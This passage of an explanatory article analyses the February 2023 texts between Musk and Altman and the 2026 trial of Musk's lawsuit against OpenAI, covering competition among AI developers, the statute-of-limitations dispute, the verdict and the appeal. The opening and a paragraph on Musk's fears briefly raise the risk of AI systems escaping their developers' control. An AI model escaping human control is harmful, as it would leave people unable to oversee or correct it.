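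Even well-behaved competitors might build systems that nobody can control. Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." If three hypothetical developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of their AI, there would be about a 14 per cent chance that at least one of them did. The others might be able to contain the failure, as Brockman hoped in 2016, but having more developers would not make any single system safer.

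### The position at the end of 2026

Nearly four years after the texts, no company has unilateral control over AGI. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none of the three is far ahead of the others. OpenAI helped create this competition in ways Altman did not mention to Musk. Seven of its former leaders founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI.

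The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. They make a complete monopoly harder, because a company cannot recall a model that other people have copied. But they would be a weak check on a developer whose lead was growing quickly, and few people have the computing power to run them on a large scale.

Public models are also an incomplete guide to who is ahead, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. This matters more now that AI does a growing share of the research. Brockman said during the trial that AI was writing 70 to 80 per cent of OpenAI's code, Big Technology reported. Coding is only one part of research, so the figure does not measure how much faster OpenAI now improves its models. But if a company's research went twice as fast, a three-month lead would represent as much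 progress as a six-month lead did before.

If all the companies speed up together, a lead of the same number of months may become a much larger lead in capability. If one company speeds up more than the others, it could pull away, and OpenAI's success in catching Google would no longer guarantee that no single company will control AGI.

The companies have not agreed to slow down. The White House agreement that OpenAI, xAI and four other companies signed in September 2026 covers only safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the agreement has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in the model each laboratory still gains just as much from going faster.

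### What Musk's reply disputed

Musk answered that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He did not deny that OpenAI had acted as a check on Google or that sole control of AGI would be bad, and he did not say which danger he meant.

Musk's public post of the previous day suggests he may have been worried about Microsoft's hold on OpenAI. Even if Microsoft did control OpenAI, Altman's claim could still be true, because with two giants competing, neither has sole control. In a 2024 filing quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, Musk's lawyers went further and accused OpenAI and Microsoft of using his donations to build "a for-profit monopoly". This did contradict Altman, but it was hard to argue when OpenAI was competing with Google, Anthropic and Musk's own company.

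Musk may instead have been thinking of AI that escapes everyone's control. He had feared this for years, and his lawyer Steven Molo wanted to raise it at the trial. "We all could die," Molo told the judge, who limited what an expert witness could say on the subject (Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026)). If Musk meant this in 2023, Altman's point about Google did not address it. Altman replied "i agree with that", but did not explain why AGI would be less likely to kill people if several companies built it.

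## What did the texts count for in the lawsuit?

The texts almost certainly made no difference to the result. Musk lost because the jury decided he had sued too late. All his claims were late only if he knew enough to sue, or had reason to find out, by August 2022. He and Altman exchanged the texts six months later, and the record does not show that the jury saw them.

### The claims and the defences

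Three claims reached the jury. The main one was breach of charitable trust. Musk said he had given money for an open-source nonprofit, and that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had used it to build something else. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning they had gained at his expense and should give the gain back. He accused Microsoft of knowingly helping them breach the trust.

Press reports differ on how much money was at stake. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk sought hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from OpenAI's board and an end to its for-profit status. The Decoder (2026) put the sum at $134 billion, and Bloomberg Government put it at "tens of billions". Fortune (2026) noted on the first day of jury selection that Musk did not want the money for himself. Earlier that month he had asked for any damages to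 go to OpenAI's charity.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had donated without conditions, and that the company had to restructure to keep up with Google DeepMind. They also argued that he had no right to enforce a charitable trust, and that he had waited too long to sue.

Another of OpenAI's defences was "unclean hands", the rule that someone who asks a court for fairness must have acted fairly in the same matter. Some of the exhibits that The Verge listed would have suited this defence. In February 2018, as Musk was leaving OpenAI's board, Zilis asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing". Musk told her to, and said he would actively try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. He had already hired Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI in June 2017, while still its co-chair, and joked in an email that OpenAI's people were "gonna want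 to kill me".

Those messages show that Musk had already poached staff from OpenAI by February 2023, when Altman promised not to hurt Tesla by hiring its staff, evidently in response to a complaint from Musk. This would still have been a minor point in court, because poaching engineers has little to do with whether a charity misused its donors' money, and the jury never ruled on unclean hands.

### Why the case went to trial

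OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. On 15 January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's request and granted Microsoft's in part. The ruling is on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. In deciding such a request, a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing it and asks only whether there is a real factual dispute for a jury to settle, so the ruling did not mean that Musk had proved his claims.

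The judge spent much of the ruling on whether Musk could sue. Traditionally, only a state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. California's highest court relaxed that rule in 1964, allowing suits by people with a "special interest" in the trust, and an influential restatement of American trust law now includes the donor who created the trust among those people. The judge cited a case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. When the university failed to hire a qualified person, a court let the donor sue.

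OpenAI argued that Musk had lost any such right by giving through donor-advised funds, which legally owned the money once he had paid it in. It relied on the case of Philip Pinkert, who had sued Charles Schwab over the fees on his fund and lost. The judge thought the cases were too different, because Pinkert was complaining about his fund's fees and Musk about what a charity had done with money that the funds sent on his advice. She added that OpenAI's rule would leave many charitable trusts with fewer people able to enforce them.

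The judge found the evidence disputed on whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts, so she left that question to the jury. She also let two fraud claims proceed, though neither reached the jury. She allowed one because it rested on the trust claim. For the other, she cited Altman's and Brockman's assurances about the nonprofit, Brockman's private notes, and factual disputes over whether Musk had relied on the assurances and when he should have discovered any fraud.

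The judge dismissed two of Musk's claims against Microsoft. His side conceded the one for interfering with a contract, and she rejected the one for unjust enrichment because Microsoft had received nothing directly from him. She kept the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach, citing evidence of what its executives knew. In early 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

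The judge also cited notes of an October 2020 Microsoft meeting at which the chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company should think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Musk had posted the month before that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The post helped him show that Microsoft knew of his objection, but it also gave the defence evidence that he had known the relevant facts in 2020.

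Both sides treated the ruling as a comment on the merits. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said it confirmed there was "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances, and quoted *Macbeth* on false faces and false hearts. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment.

### How the deadlines worked

Under the statutes of limitations, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. For the claim against Microsoft, which he added later, the cut-off was 14 November 2021. The American Bazaar gives all three cut-off dates.

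Under the discovery rule, the time limit for suing starts to run when the claimant discovers the harm or has reason to discover it, which may be later than when the harm happened. A claimant who sees warning signs cannot delay that start by declining to look into them. In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI quoted a California decision under which the time starts to run once the claimant learns "facts that should raise suspicion and trigger a further investigation".

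The dispute over timing was therefore about what Musk knew and when he knew it. These are the deadlines for several possible starting dates.

| If Musk knew enough to investigate in | Two-year deadline | Three-year deadline | Suing in August 2024 was |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018, when Altman sent him the terms of the for-profit arm | August 2020 | August 2021 | too late |
| March 2019, when OpenAI announced it | March 2021 | March 2022 | too late |
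| September 2020, when he called OpenAI "captured" | September 2022 | September 2023 | too late |
| October 2022, when he texted Altman about a "bait and switch" | October 2024 | October 2025 | in time |
| January 2023, when Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment | January 2025 | January 2026 | in time |
| February 2023, when he posted about OpenAI and the two men texted | February 2025 | February 2026 | in time |

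The February 2023 texts came after all three cut-offs, so they could not show by themselves that Musk had sued too late. If he had first learned of the problem that week, all his claims would have been in time. The same is true of the angry "bait and switch" text, which he sent about eleven weeks after the latest cut-off.

The same is true of the 17 February post, in which Musk called OpenAI "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". OpenAI's lawyers introduced it as an exhibit, and a public archive of the trial exhibits describes it as an anchor of the limitations defence. The post could not have anchored that defence without earlier evidence, because it fits Musk's own account quite well. He said he had discovered the true state of affairs in 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced the $10 billion deal, and he wrote the indignant post 25 days after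 that announcement.

The post was more useful to OpenAI when combined with Musk's sworn testimony from before the trial. He testified that as early as 2017 he had suspected Altman and Brockman of really wanting "a closed-source maximum-profit entity". He had used nearly the same words in the post, so a lawyer could argue that he already believed in 2017 what he published in 2023. But he may have been describing an older, vaguer suspicion in words he had since become used to.

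Musk's claims would still have been too late if the time limits were counted back from his first lawsuit, which he filed in state court in February 2024 and later withdrew. The cut-offs would then have been about the end of February 2021 and February 2022, still after the events of 2018 to 2020 on which OpenAI relied.

### What the defence relied on

The most damaging document was probably the term sheet that Altman emailed to Musk on 31 August 2018. It was an investor summary of the proposed for-profit arm, including how the company might raise money and commercialise its technology. A warning box at the top contained advice to investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", which made the venture sound less commercial than it was, but the document plainly described a for-profit partnership with investors.

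Musk did not reply. Zilis forwarded the email that day to Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money. Birchall called the plan a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and doubted that it matched OpenAI's story about a noble cause. This is strong evidence that someone close to Musk understood the plan almost six years before the federal lawsuit, though it does not prove that Musk did.

Further notices followed, starting with the draft announcement in March 2019. In April, Altman texted Musk asking whether he had time to talk about Microsoft's investment, which became public in July. In July 2020, an OpenAI manager told Birchall that the for-profit arm would take over the rent Musk had been paying. In late October 2020, a month after Musk's "captured" post, Altman asked Musk for advice on a further Microsoft investment, and Musk said he could talk in the next day or two.

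OpenAI also argued that the two-year limitations period for unjust enrichment began no later than Musk's last payment, on 14 September 2020. It would then have ended in September 2022, nearly two years before he sued.

Musk's answer to much of this was that OpenAI had changed gradually and that its announcements hid how far it had gone. Altman told him in March 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman ever told him the size of the profit cap, under which investors would receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got its residual share. She also found no evidence that Altman told him OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. A donor might reasonably accept a small commercial subsidiary but object when it took over the charity.

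In January, these competing accounts had been enough to get Musk a trial. At the trial he described three phases in his slow realisation that OpenAI was becoming a business, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer (2026) found this convenient and thought the jury had paid it little attention. Gradual discovery is plausible, but it was an awkward account for Musk because he had to prove that he had no reason to investigate until the last phase. By September 2020 he had publicly said that OpenAI was the opposite of open and controlled by Microsoft. He could have sent a lawyer to look at its documents then.

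Musk sent his lawyer, Alex Spiro, to OpenAI's headquarters in May 2023 to review documents about its structure. He arranged the visit that month in a text conversation with Spiro, Altman and Birchall, where he wrote that he worried Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". This was the clearest explanation of his fears that he gave Altman that year, and it came three months after Altman had asked him what OpenAI should do differently. The exchange supports Musk's claim that he was still finding things out in 2023, but it also shows how easily he could have asked earlier.

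In October 2025, OpenAI argued that Musk had brought his fraud and unjust enrichment claims too late. It challenged his main claim, the trust claim, on other grounds, mainly that he had no right to sue. It lost that argument in January, then defeated the trust claim at trial by arguing that it, too, was filed too late.

### What each side could have taken from the texts

Musk's lawyers might have wanted to quote two statements from Altman's texts. Altman wrote that OpenAI had "screwed some stuff up", and that he did not think OpenAI would have happened without Musk.

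Altman's mention of mistakes is too vague to be much of an admission. A lawyer could have asked him on the stand which mistakes he meant, but he could have named a clumsy product launch as easily as a breach of trust.

Altman's tribute to Musk mattered less in the lawsuit than it might seem. To prove unjust enrichment, Musk had to show that OpenAI received a benefit from him and that keeping it was unjust. Nobody seriously disputed that OpenAI had benefited from his $38 million. Altman was probably thanking him for his advice, reputation and contacts, which may have mattered more to OpenAI's success than the money but did not fit his legal claims as well. OpenAI argued that skill and labour cannot be held in trust, because a trust needs property. The judge also noted that Musk's unjust enrichment claim did not concern his services.

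OpenAI could have pointed out that Musk's reply to Altman's long, apologetic message did not mention a donation, a promise or a nonprofit. If Musk believed that Altman had stolen a charity from him, this was a natural moment to say so. But the omission is weak evidence, because Musk was writing a one-sentence reply to a message about hurt feelings. He had also complained about the "bait and switch" only four months before, and his post the previous day said that OpenAI was not what he had intended.

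The texts could have mattered more to the two men's credibility. In the trial's second week, the judge said the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), whose writer had seen no conclusive evidence among the documents. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, began questioning Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman paused and said, "I think so," but Bloomberg Government quoted him as saying, "I believe so."

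The February texts might have made Altman more likeable to jurors by showing his private warmth towards Musk, but his own testimony made them risky for OpenAI to use. Molo asked Altman about his October 2022 reply to the "bait and switch" text, in which Altman had agreed that the situation felt bad. Altman said he had simply been trying to calm Musk down, the Daily Journal reported. After that answer, Molo could have asked whether Altman wrote "you're my hero" in February 2023 for the same reason.

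Molo also asked Altman, over an objection from the defence, whether his offer of shares in the October exchange was a bribe. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, reported that Molo asked whether Musk's "bait and switch" in the same exchange amounted to saying that Altman had stolen a charity, and that Altman looked confused and answered, "No?"

That October exchange was more useful to Musk's lawyers than the February texts. Within a few lines, it contained an accusation about money, a partial concession and an offer of shares.

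### Did the jury see them?

It is unclear from the public record whether either side introduced the February texts at trial or read them aloud. The Verge's list of exhibits includes the October 2022 exchange, Musk's March 2023 post and the May 2023 conversation about reviewing documents, but not the February texts. But the list stops on 1 May, eleven days before Altman testified, so a lawyer may have used them later.

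Altman did tell the jury how painful he had found Musk's attacks. He could say that from memory, without anyone showing him the messages.

Musk's reason for continuing his attacks, that "the fate of civilization is at stake", is the most famous line in the exchange and would have been the hardest to use in the lawsuit. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the judge made clear early on that she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. She said the risk of human extinction was outside the scope of the case. This limit was sensible because a charity can misuse a donation whether or not its technology is dangerous, and the danger of AI would not have extended Musk's deadline.

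### The verdict

According to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), the jury had eight questions to answer, starting with those about the statute of limitations because they could make the rest unnecessary. Both sides had agreed to the verdict form's instructions in advance.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They answered two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). Field (2026) reported in *Elon Musk loses his case against Sam Altman* that two claims were filed too late and that the third also failed. The claim against Microsoft presumably failed because it depended on the trust claim.

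MLex's summary also wrongly describes the verdict as a finding that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman did not breach Musk's charitable trust. The jury did not decide whether there was a trust or whether anyone had breached it (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its conclusion, but she adopted it at once. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public (2026). She thought substantial evidence supported the verdict, and said this was why she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

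Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote. He called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", and said she had given a licence to loot charities to anyone who could keep it quiet for a few years.

Musk was right that the verdict did not clear Altman and Brockman of the accusation. But the jury found that he knew enough, or should have, years before he sued, which is hard to reconcile with his story of being deceived until 2023. In complaining about quiet looting, he also overlooked the discovery rule, under which the limitations period does not start until a donor has reason to suspect something. He lost because OpenAI's change had been visible enough to give him that reason years earlier.

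Deadlines also had a practical purpose in this case. Witnesses at the trial were trying to remember conversations from almost nine years before, and investors had put many billions of dollars into a company whose structure Musk was asking the court to undo. If he had sued in 2019 or 2020, memories would have been fresher and there would have been much less to undo.

### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because a precedent for looting charities would be "incredibly destructive" to charitable giving. He overstated the danger, since one trial court's decision does not bind other courts and state attorneys general can still enforce charitable trusts.

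Musk's appeal looks unlikely to succeed. Fortune reported that the judge suggested this after the verdict, because when Musk should have discovered the harm is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. He would have a better chance if he found a legal error, for example in how the judge told jurors to apply the deadlines, but his lawyers agreed to the verdict form, which makes some of those arguments harder.

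As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a Ninth Circuit decision, and it was unclear how far the appeal had progressed. It may have been delayed because a party must usually wait for the trial court to finish with every claim before appealing. In 2025 Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases, and the spring trial covered only the first. She left Musk's competition-law claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for the second.
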